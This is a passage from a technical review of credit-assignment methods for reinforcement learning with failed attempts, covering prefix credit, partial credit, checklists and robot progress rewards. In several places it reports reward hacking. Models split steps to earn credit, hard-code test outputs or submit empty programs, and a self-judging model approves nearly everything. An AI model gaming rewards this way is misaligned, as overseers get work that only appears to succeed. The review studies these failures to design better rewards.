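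Attempts can also be varied without being useful. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's attempts were the most varied, but it solved only 4.5% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt. A model can keep its coverage despite many penalties, as Zhu and colleagues found when they trained one on penalties alone. However, their pass@256 counts independent attempts, while Jiang and colleagues' pass@3 counts attempts that build on one another, so it reflects both coverage and information from earlier attempts.

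Liufu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the information in a failed attempt. After a failed first patch, they had models try again either with the failure shown or from scratch. Seeing the failure lowered the success rate from 13.7% to 11.6% for the untrained model and from 18.6% to 15.7% for the GRPO-trained one. Only the model trained on such retries benefited, rising from 17.0% to 19.0%. Even for that model, seeing the rejected patch without the test output lowered the rate to 15.7%. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent did better on MineSweeper when given only its written reflections (80.5%) than when also given its full earlier attempts (74.4%). A failed attempt therefore helps the next one only if it yields a usable diagnosis and the policy has learned to act on it.

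## Labeling steps instead of whole attempts

Even when successive attempts share credit, every step within an attempt gets the same score. With a separate label for each step, training could reward C for finding the faulty function and penalize B only for its wrong boundary. This requires first identifying the step where each attempt went wrong.

### Finding the first error

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step in a solution is correct. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about 18 pink plastic flamingos in a yard. On Saturday, neighbors take a third of them, paint those white and put them back. On Sunday, they add 18 more pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos than white ones there are.

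| Step in the model's solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Friday: 18 pink | 1.00 |
| Saturday: 12 + 6 = 18 pink, and 6 white | 0.19 |
| Sunday: 18 + 18 = 36 pink | 0.98 |
| 36 − 6 = 30 more pink than white | 1.00 |

The right answer is 24, because only 12 pink flamingos were left on Saturday. The score drops at that mistake, then rises again because the later steps follow correctly from the wrong total. The four scores average 0.79, which would be too high a reward for a wrong answer, but the first low score is at the step where the mistake occurs.

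Training results also support using the scores only to locate errors. When Ren and colleagues added step scores to the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six math benchmarks fell from 39.2% to 37.7%. Liu and colleagues tried a similar mixture on three models, and it did worse than GRPO on all three.

Liu and colleagues' own method uses the scores only to locate the first error, with the same 0.8 cutoff they used to count good prefixes. They chose that cutoff by testing several on 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark with known first errors.

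| Threshold | Exact step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

They chose 0.8 as a compromise. They considered only late detections harmful, because a late detection means that training credits a wrong step, while an early one only leaves some good steps without credit.

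### What a good prefix earns

Liu and colleagues call their method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). Each step of a correct attempt earns a reward of 1. In a failed attempt, each step before the first error earns 0.5, and everything from that error on earns 0. An attempt's score is the average reward over its text. Training subtracts the group's average score from each step's reward and, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

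Suppose a group contains one correct attempt and one failure, each with five steps of equal length, and the failure goes wrong only at the last step. The failure scores 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.4, so the group average is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. With a uniform label, the average would be 0.5.

| Steps | Advantage with a uniform label | Advantage with prefix credit |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps of the correct attempt | +0.5 | +0.3 |
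| Four good steps of the failure | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| The error | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Prefix credit reduces the penalty on the good prefix but doesn't remove it. If both attempts share their first four steps, the two updates to those steps cancel under the uniform label and add up to +0.1 with prefix credit. The gap between the right last step and the wrong one is 1.0 either way, so prefix credit doesn't weaken the training signal about the mistake.

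This example also shows that flagging an error too early can do harm. If the detector wrongly flags the third step, the failed attempt scores 0.2 and the group average is 0.6. The third and fourth steps, both good, then get −0.6, which is worse than the −0.5 they would get from a uniform label.

Whether a good prefix gains or loses probability depends mostly on how many other attempts succeed. The next table assumes eight attempts of equal length, with a good prefix making up the first 34% of each failed attempt (the average in Liu and colleagues' sample).

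| Successes out of eight | Good prefix | From the first error on | Uniform label, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.23 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −0.09 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

The method rewards good prefixes on hard problems, even when every attempt fails and GRPO would provide no training signal, but it only reduces the penalty on them on easy problems. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that sets negative values in the good prefix to zero, so that training never directly lowers the probability of those steps.

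They prove that prefix credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in a simplified setting, where each attempt is a series of two-way choices and only one path is correct. With 20 choices, a random policy finds that path about once in a million attempts. If only full success earns credit, the number of attempts needed grows almost exponentially with the length of the path. If correct prefixes also earn credit, it grows roughly in proportion to the length. The proof assumes a perfect detector. It also assumes that failures without credit cause no update, so it shows how much learning slows when failures are ignored, but not what happens when they are penalized.

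### Results on math problems

The table gives average accuracy over eight math benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question. The last model is instruction-tuned, and the researchers turned off its long reasoning mode.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | VPPO | VPPO, no penalty on good prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
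| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

GRPO without division is the fairer comparison because VPPO also leaves out the division. The best version of VPPO scores 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than this baseline. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one of the eight benchmarks, a 2025 competition set on which its score rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

Removing the remaining penalties on good prefixes helped the instruction-tuned model but hurt both base models, which suggests that the penalties weren't always suppressing valuable behavior. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model writes better prefixes, which should be shielded more from penalties. Even a prefix without errors can be a poor start, and on a problem where most attempts succeed, a mild penalty moves the policy toward openings that work more often.

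The pass@k results are more favorable to the suppression argument. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, VPPO's lead over standard GRPO grew from 1.4 points with one attempt to 6.6 with 128 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 2.0 to 3.5 for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the instruction-tuned model, VPPO led by 1.4 points with one attempt and 2.5 with 128, but was slightly behind with 8 or 16. VPPO should have a larger lead at high k if prefix credit preserves approaches that GRPO discards.

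However, GRPO did not reduce coverage below the untrained level, so any suppression is relative to training with the finer label. With 128 attempts, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base solved 47.0% of the problems, the GRPO-trained version 49.9% and the VPPO-trained version 53.4%.

Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base was about the same whether the good prefix got a credit of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but it fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's, with 0.9. At that level, a failure with a long good prefix gets nearly as much credit as a success.

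### Splitting work into more steps

VPPO prompts the model to number its steps, and a program uses those numbers to divide up the solution. The model can therefore earn more credit by changing how it numbers its steps, without reasoning any better.

Suppose a solution has five equal steps, and the third contains five lines, of which only the last is wrong. If those five lines are labeled as one step, they all count as the error, and the good prefix is 40% of the solution. If the model numbers each line as its own step, the first four join the good prefix, which rises to 56% even though the text and the mistake are the same.

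Models learned to do this during training. For one problem about two linear functions, a model trained with credit for the full prefix got the right answer in 26 numbered steps, including "Isolate x" and "Solve for b". A model trained with a corrected version of the method got the same answer in four steps.

The correction is to trim the credit so that it stops some distance before the first error, and splitting the work just before a mistake earns no credit. The best distance was the length of the question in tokens, which kept the number of steps much lower and raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%. Trimming by 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and trimming by a tenth of the attempt gave 34.5%. Without trimming, the method beat GRPO without division by only 0.4 points.

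In near misses, trimming gives the last good steps before the error the same penalty as the error itself. These steps are often the ones that brought the attempt closest to success.

### Repairing a near miss

Ren and colleagues repair near misses. When at least two attempts in a group fail, their method picks the failed attempt with the largest correct opening, penalizing attempts of unusual length. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, is given the correct answer and rewrites everything from the first error on. The repaired attempt replaces the original and counts as a success.

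If a method like this repaired B in the running example, the group would have two successes instead of one. GRPO's advantage for B's good steps would rise from −0.58 to +1.00. But the advantage for C and D would fall from −0.58 to −1.00, so C's useful search for the faulty function would be penalized more heavily.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.2% |
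| Whole attempts replaced | 43.4% |
| Near misses repaired by a 32-billion-parameter model | 44.6% |
| Near misses repaired by DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |

Much of the improvement over reinforcement learning alone probably comes from the stronger model's help. Keeping the learner's own opening also scores better than replacing the whole attempt, which is the more relevant comparison. However, the replacement scores are identical to those listed for a separate method, LUFFY, which may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the opening.

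The researchers also introduce a measure of how close failed attempts come to succeeding. *Near-miss@k* is the share of failed attempts whose first error falls in the last *k* steps. A 10-step attempt with an error only in the last step counts at *k* = 1. The 20-step proof with a sign error in step 3 would count only at *k* = 18 or higher, and the researchers used values of 1, 2 and 3.

Near-miss@k was lower throughout training with repairs than with GRPO. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that less useful reasoning is wasted. This is possible, because near misses that become successes no longer count as failures. But their method also produced much longer answers, which lowers the measure even when errors come at the same relative point. An error nine tenths of the way through leaves one step after it in a 10-step answer and three in a 30-step answer. Near-miss@k would also fall if the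 policy made its mistakes earlier.

### Search agents that found the answer

Finding the first error is easier when the task has a visible milestone. A search agent has to retrieve the right information before it can answer, and a program can check whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. In *TSPO*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 51,713 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. Every successful attempt had retrieved the answer, and so had 62% of the failed ones.

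In one of these failures, an agent named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics as "Wilhelm Röntgen", and the checker rejected the answer because the expected one was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another agent retrieved a page on epithelium, the correct tissue type, and then answered "Endoderm". The first failure is an error by the checker, and labeling the search steps would not fix it.

The method in *TSPO* credits each turn up to the one that first retrieved the answer, then compares attempts turn by turn. The next table shows the advantages for a group of three attempts, with full credit for the turns that led to the evidence.

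| Attempt | Uniform label | Turns up to the evidence | Later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.41 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Found the evidence, answered wrongly | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Never found the evidence | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

This removes the penalty on successful searches. But turn labels worked best when they were used only in groups where every attempt failed, while mixed groups kept the uniform label. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.254 on four question sets with GRPO's usual labels, 0.295 with turn labels in all groups, and 0.300 with turn labels only in groups without a success. About two thirds of the gain from 0.254 to 0.300 came from one set of 125 questions, where the number of correct answers rose from 26 to 41.

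In the best version, an agent that finds the evidence but answers wrongly still gets the same full penalty as any other failure whenever another attempt succeeds. This version's advantage over GRPO must therefore come from groups in which GRPO penalizes no attempts and the agent learns nothing. In the researchers' test with the larger model, at least 40% of groups were like this throughout training. The uniform label seems to have done more harm here by hiding differences between failures than by penalizing good searches, which fits the results for Liu and colleagues' base models.

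When every attempt fails, the size of the credit makes no difference. If two of five attempts found the evidence, their early turns get +1.22 and those of the other three get −0.82, whether the credit is 0.5 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the credit's size. Ma and colleagues found similar performance with both values.

### Dropping harmful steps from coding runs

Failed coding attempts rarely have such a clear milestone. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 read each failed run and mark the harmful steps. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the other steps, leaving the harmful ones visible only as context. Marking 5,000 failed runs cost $660.

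The runs came from another agent, so this is imitation and involves no penalty. The table gives results for seven attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench problems.

| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failures, harmful steps dropped | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes, plus failures with harmful steps dropped | 32.2% | 45.8% |
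| Both, with harmful steps dropped from both | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The untrained model solved 7.0% of problems per attempt, so training on failed runs alone produced most of the improvement that training on successful runs did. Adding failures to successes lowered the result by 2.4 points, while adding them without their harmful steps raised it by 1.3 points. That gain is close to the 1.1 points by which two models trained on the same data typically differ. The gain of about one point with failures alone is more reliable because it is an average over several training runs. Dropping harmful steps from failures also raised the share of problems solved at least once in seven attempts, but never above the 45.8% reached by training on successes alone.

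On 444 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, the marker caught only 28% of the harmful ones, so most harmful steps stayed in the training data. About 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. For failed attempts, using this filter still worked better than using none.

For successful attempts, labeling steps worked worse than not labeling them. The marker's instructions define a harmful step as one that leads away from the shortest correct path, such as opening an irrelevant file, but in a successful run such detours may be useful exploration. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a narrower rule for expert coding runs, dropping only steps that caused error messages in the terminal, such as invalid commands. It keeps steps whose errors came from reproducing the bug or running tests, because those errors are informative. The rule improved performance by more than 2 points.

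### Locating mistakes in long tasks

Process reward models for mathematics work on short solutions with clear steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can find the first mistake in longer work. Human annotators marked the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task, so reading an irrelevant file would not count.

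| Task | Exact first mistake, six judges | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 7–27% | 28 |
| Computer use | 23–32% | 33 |
| Biological data analysis | 37–63% | 10 |

The judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of failed software runs and came within three steps in 49%. If a judge placed the mistake three steps late, a method like VPPO would give credit to the mistake and the steps that followed from it.

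The researchers trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 labeled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. Rewarding Scout only for labeling every step of a run correctly would have given nearly all its analyses a score of zero, repeating the problem of uniform failure labels. The researchers considered averaging the share of good steps it marked correct and the share of mistakes it caught, but a model could score 0.5 that way by calling every step correct. They multiplied the two shares instead, so that strategy scores zero, and gave separate credit for a correct verdict on the whole run.

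Using Scout to pick the best of several finished runs also raised agents' success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. The researchers propose using Scout to label steps in training but did not test that. Unlike choosing among finished runs, training a policy against a detector can teach the policy to exploit it, as happened with the models that split their steps.

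Better detectors would not help with every failure. In about 43% of the failed runs, the researchers found no single turning point because the failure built up gradually, so no step is the correct one to label as the first error. If the detector flags nothing in these runs, VPPO falls back on giving the whole run zero, and if it flags a minor slip, everything afterward gets zero.

### Sound work after a mistake

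Even after a clear first error, many later steps can be correct. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the step after a mistake was also wrong 40% of the time, against 3% after a correct step. In computer use, the figures were 58% and 5%. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster, but many steps right after a mistake were still correct, and VPPO would treat all of those like the error.

Some steps after the first mistake correct it. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which expose mistakes that the agents' own reasoning misses, though they call the comparison provisional. Labeling that stops at the first error would penalize an agent that starts to recover but runs out of time, even though its recovery steps are worth keeping.

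Dropping only the harmful steps avoids this. JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* describes a coding run in which the agent, against its instructions, began fixing a bug before reproducing it. The method doesn't train the model to copy that step but still trains it on the later ones, including one that repaired a faulty test script. Cutting the run at the mistake would have removed that repair from the training data.

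When an automatic checker can judge parts of an answer separately, a mistake in one part need not affect the label of another. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems where a statement could be true, false or undetermined. Each answer contains a section arguing for each possibility, and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, tests the proofs in the "true" and "false" sections. Every section gets the advantage of the whole answer plus a weighted advantage of its own. If a wrong answer has an overall advantage of −1 and a section with a valid proof gets +1 at a weight of 0.5, that section's total is −0.5, while the rest of the answer can get the full −1.

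The method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 1.8% to 6.4% on three models. Part of that gain may come from letting the model repair rejected proofs during testing. Lean checks only the formal version of a problem, so if the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement could get credit.

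## Partial credit for the whole attempt

Finding the first error in an attempt requires a judge that can assess every step. *Partial credit* is simpler because each attempt gets a single score, and a failure can score anything from 0 to just below full success. For a repair, the obvious score is the share of tests it passes, which gives A, B, C and D rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes from these rewards, first for all four attempts and then for a group without A.

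| Attempt | Pass/fail label | Share of tests passed | Share of tests passed, no A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct repair | +1.73 | +1.40 | – |
| B: one boundary wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| C: finds the function, runs out of time | −0.58 | −1.24 | −1.14 |
| D: hard-coded outputs | −0.58 | +0.41 | +1.30 |

Partial credit leaves B's penalty unchanged, more than doubles C's and rewards D for cheating. Without A, a pass/fail label would produce no update, while partial credit would push the policy strongly toward hard-coded outputs. A finer label can do harm if it ranks the failures in the wrong order.

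### Rewarding the share of tests passed

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with a pass/fail one. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on 403 newer problems. Most runs used GRPO, but one pair used RLOO, which, like *SWE-Master*, computes advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. Within each pair of runs, only the reward differed.

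| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered it by 2.2 points. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons, by about seven to nine problems each time. One gap of that size could easily be chance. In the first comparison, for example, the model solved 15 test problems only after pass/fail training and 8 only after training with partial credit. Four gaps in the same direction are less likely to be chance, although all four comparisons used the same test problems. If pass/fail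 labels suppressed useful approaches that partial credit would preserve, pass@16 should have been higher with partial credit.

With GRPO, partial credit sped up the DeepSeek model's early learning, but the lead faded as training went on. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, probably because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four attempts passes a tenth of the tests and the others pass none, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed them all, while RLOO gives it +0.1.

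Two refinements did no better on the DeepSeek model. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. Using partial credit for the first third of training and pass/fail after that gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as pass/fail throughout.

### Updates that cancel out

The partial scores did distinguish between failures. Among groups where scores varied, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates, using a single-update test like the one Deng and colleagues used on right and wrong answers.

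They took 392 problems that an early version of the model had failed on every attempt and had DeepSeek-R1 write a correct solution to each. An update based on partial credit barely changed the model's probability of producing that solution. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the probability rose noticeably.

Individual attempts had effects, but often in opposite directions. One problem asked for each number in a grid to be replaced by the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous number and then divided it by each entry. Partial credit encouraged this attempt because it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. It penalized another attempt that was closer to a proper solution but passed fewer tests because of a logic error.

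To find out how common this is, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failures into near misses, which needed a small fix, and wrong approaches, such as a different algorithm or a heuristic fitted to the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the best wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss, just as D passes more than B. In 57.4% of all the groups, partial credit encouraged at least one wrong approach and penalized at least one near miss.

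The second figure depends heavily on the judge. With other instructions and a second judge, GPT-5.4, it fell as low as 21.5%, while the first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The first figure means that the best near miss did at least as well as the best wrong approach in nearly two thirds of the groups. The share of tests passed is therefore a noisy measure of progress, but a higher share doesn't generally mean less progress. The single-update test tracks the exact text of one solution by another model, so it could miss progress toward other correct programs, though the final scores don't suggest that it missed much. All the problems were short Python exercises, and results might differ for larger repairs.

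### Credit for code that runs

Partial credit did worse in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), where the researchers trained models to write in less common programming languages such as Fortran and OCaml. They tried giving some credit to programs that ran without errors but produced the wrong output, and some to programs that passed only the public tests. The models were very likely to exploit both. They submitted empty programs, which run without errors, or hard-coded the public tests, as D did, and called the result a "draft answer".

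The researchers settled on a pass/fail reward. It worked even for a model that started at only 0.09% accuracy, so a few successes were evidently enough for learning to start. If all problems were equally hard, 32 attempts at each would, at that accuracy, produce at least one success on about 3% of them, or roughly 150 of the 5,369 training problems.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, deliberately reward milestones like these:

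| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

They chose this scale after finding that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, in some cases because the model had computed the answer but left out the print statement. But a one-line program that prints "0" also earns 0.6, and solving the whole problem adds only 0.4.

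In a pilot with 20 problems, the researchers' best model wrote valid syntax 60% of the time, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and one of its programs passed at least one test. Two other runs fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. The researchers did not train a model with a pass/fail reward for comparison. The reported averages also don't match the reward formula, which is 0.6 times the score above plus 0.4 for passing a security check. Every program passed that check, so with 45% valid syntax the average should be at least 0.45, but the paper lists 0.40. The pilot is very weak evidence that staged credit helps.

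### Partial credit only when every attempt fails

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit only in groups where every attempt fails, because the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. For each failed attempt at a math problem, a language model finds the first error by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. The attempt's score is the share of its steps that come before the error, adjusted by an S-shaped curve.

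This score applies to the whole attempt, unlike the prefix credit in the previous section. Suppose the good prefixes of four failures cover 80%, 40%, 40% and 0% of their steps. If we ignore the curve, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training reinforces every step of the best failure, including its mistake.

The researchers' proof for a simplified task shows both the benefit and the cost. Each attempt has two steps, and the second can be right only if the first is. The policy gets the first step right with probability p, and then the second with probability q. With groups of two attempts and a perfect judge, the average push toward each right step is proportional to these amounts:

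| Label | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | p(1−p)q | pq(1−q) |
| Half credit for a right first step | p(1−p) | p²q(1−q) |

With a pass/fail label, how fast the agent learns the first step depends on q. If the second step succeeds only 1% of the time, the first step gets 1% of the push it would get with partial credit. But partial credit slows learning of the second step, because an attempt with only the first step right scores higher than one with neither right, so training reinforces its wrong second step. When p and q both start at one half, partial credit still does better overall. After one update, the chance of complete success is 29.0% with partial credit and 28.2% without, and partial credit stays ahead throughout training. Neither label makes the right first step less likely on average.

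The gains were small. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% on nine math benchmarks before training and 63.7% after GRPO. After training with partial credit, it averaged 64.9% using one judge and 64.6% using another, over four runs each. Four other models gained 0.7 to 1.0 points over GRPO. The method used partial credit only in the first three of 12 passes through the training data.

The results for repeated attempts differ from those of Li and colleagues. Out of 209 problems, the model trained with partial credit solved ten within 16 attempts that the GRPO model did not, while the GRPO model solved only one that the partial-credit model did not. This difference may arise because the partial credit never competes with a real success and because it comes from a judge that compares the reasoning with a correct solution.

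Chen and colleagues also trained two models only on recorded attempts from groups where every attempt had failed. Average scores on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 50.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 52.7% to 54.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on successes alone gave 49.5% and 54.2%. The researchers conclude that the method works best when failures are mostly correct, especially when, like C, they simply hit the length limit. It helps less when attempts go wrong early.

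### Checklists

Some tasks have no tests to run, but their requirements can be listed. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing a set number of bullet points without using a certain word. One language model turned each instruction into a checklist, and another judged the response on each item. The reward was the share of items satisfied. For comparison, the researchers also had the judge give a single yes or no for the whole response. The table shows scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check.

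| Judge | Before training | Single yes or no | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 73.9% | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| 120 billion parameters | 73.9% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. Much of its benefit may therefore come from asking the judge easier questions rather than from giving partial credit. The weaker judge recognized only 48% of fully correct responses when it judged them as a whole, but 87% of satisfied items when it judged them one at a time.

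Rewarding a response only when it passes every item would test this, but the judge's errors would add up. If the judge correctly passes each satisfied item 87% of the time, independently, a correct response to a five-item checklist passes only about half the time. Averaging the item scores reduces the effect of those errors, an advantage of partial credit that is unrelated to near misses.

Dash and colleagues also worked out when a checklist brings training closer to the update that perfect pass/fail labels would produce. For a failed response that satisfies a share g of K items, it does so if

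(1 − q′ + α′g)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

q is the probability that the judge rejects a failed response as a whole, q′ is the probability that it rejects an unsatisfied item, and α′ measures how well it tells satisfied items from unsatisfied ones (0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). With the weaker judge's figures, the condition becomes (0.28 + 0.59g)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 0.34. On a five-item checklist, a response that satisfies two items meets this condition, but one that satisfies three or four does not. Partial credit therefore differs from pass/fail training most on near misses. But the formula treats all credit for a failure as an error, so it can't show whether that credit helps the policy learn.

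The judge also has to be outside the policy's control. When the model judged its own responses, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. The researchers attribute the drop to the model learning to approve nearly everything. Self-judging raised the score to 77.0% with several safeguards, including training on items with known answers.

### Progress scores for robots

Robot tasks seldom have an automatic check for success, so researchers train models to score videos of robots' attempts. Most recorded attempts are successful demonstrations, which leaves these models few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turn successes into near misses and other failures. They either cut the video short or keep it and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress toward putting the pepper on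 a shelf and none toward cleaning the pot. Changing the instruction is the reverse of hindsight relabeling, which turns failures into successes.

Their models score the end of each attempt from 1 to 5, where 4 means the result misses one minor requirement. Leaving out the artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Lee and colleagues also compared graded and pass/fail rewards on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to predict pass/fail success from video and others to predict graded progress, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress did much better than those trained on predicted success, and nearly as well as those trained on true success labels from the simulator.

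The results on a real robot were similar. In these tests, the human labels were pass/fail and the two models used the five-level scale.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Robometer, another reward model, scores progress at each frame of a video instead of only at the end. It also learns to predict which of two attempts is better and whether an attempt succeeded. The comparisons between attempts serve the same purpose as the ranking loss in T-REX. Some training examples are rewound or reversed videos, in which progress falls.

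In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted Robometer with failures from four sources: a person guiding the robot's arm, the robot's own policy, videos of human hands, and simulation. Each attempt had a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which applied only to its last frame. They then used each version of Robometer to train π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on three tasks.

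With the original Robometer, the policy succeeded in 40% of trials on average (80% at removing a lid, 35% at pouring and 5% at stacking cups). With the adapted versions, the averages ranged from 60% to 73.3%. Failures produced by guiding the arm by hand worked best, but those that took less effort to collect did nearly as well. On the stacking task, training with the original reward lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so Robometer scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved anything.

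The experiment compared sources of failures, not kinds of label, so it can't show that grading helped. Testing that would require training another version of Robometer on the same failures, all scored 0. The policy's reward also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded, so the progress score was never the only measure of success.

More accurate progress scores did not reliably produce better policies. Across 15 pairs of reward and task, a reward's accuracy in ranking recorded attempts had a correlation of only 0.40 with the trained policy's performance, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance in simulation.

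### Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A robot rewarded for progress may be able to collect rewards without finishing the task. Suppose it has to stack a cup, and its progress is 0 when the cup is on the table, 0.4 when the cup is in its gripper, and 1 when the cup is stacked. If the robot earns a reward equal to each rise in progress and loses nothing when progress falls, it earns 4 by picking the cup up and putting it down ten times, but only 1 by stacking it.

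*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding the following reward to each step leaves the best policy unchanged:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step. Φ, the *potential*, can be any measure of progress that depends only on the state. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, picking up the cup earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36, and putting it down earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.40. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −0.40 = −0.36, and the loop earns 0 in total.

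The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. If the potential is 0 once the attempt ends, the added rewards total −Φ(start), whatever happened in between. A near miss that gained 0.8 along the way loses it all at the end. Shaping can still help a learner that scores each step by the rewards that come after it. But it has no effect on GRPO when each attempt is scored by its undiscounted total, because every attempt in a group gets the same added amount and subtracting the mean removes it. If B ends up with more credit than C, the reward is not potential-based and may change which policy is best.

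Rewarding the level of progress at each step, instead of the change in progress, can also alter the best policy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues combined Robometer's progress score with a reward of −1 for every step until success. If the combined reward is their sum, a robot waiting at a progress of 0.9 still receives −0.1 per step, so it does better by finishing. But a 50-step route that stays at 0.9 would total −5 and a ten-step route that stays at 0 would total −10, so the slower route would earn more reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this, although it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy quickly.

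### What a partial score has to track

When partial credit does change an attempt's total, it should at least rank failures correctly. The most useful ranking is by gain in the policy's chance of success, which would usually put B and C above D. Ranking by the share of tests passed is different, but using tests that the policy can't see would bring the two rankings closer, because D could not hard-code their outputs.

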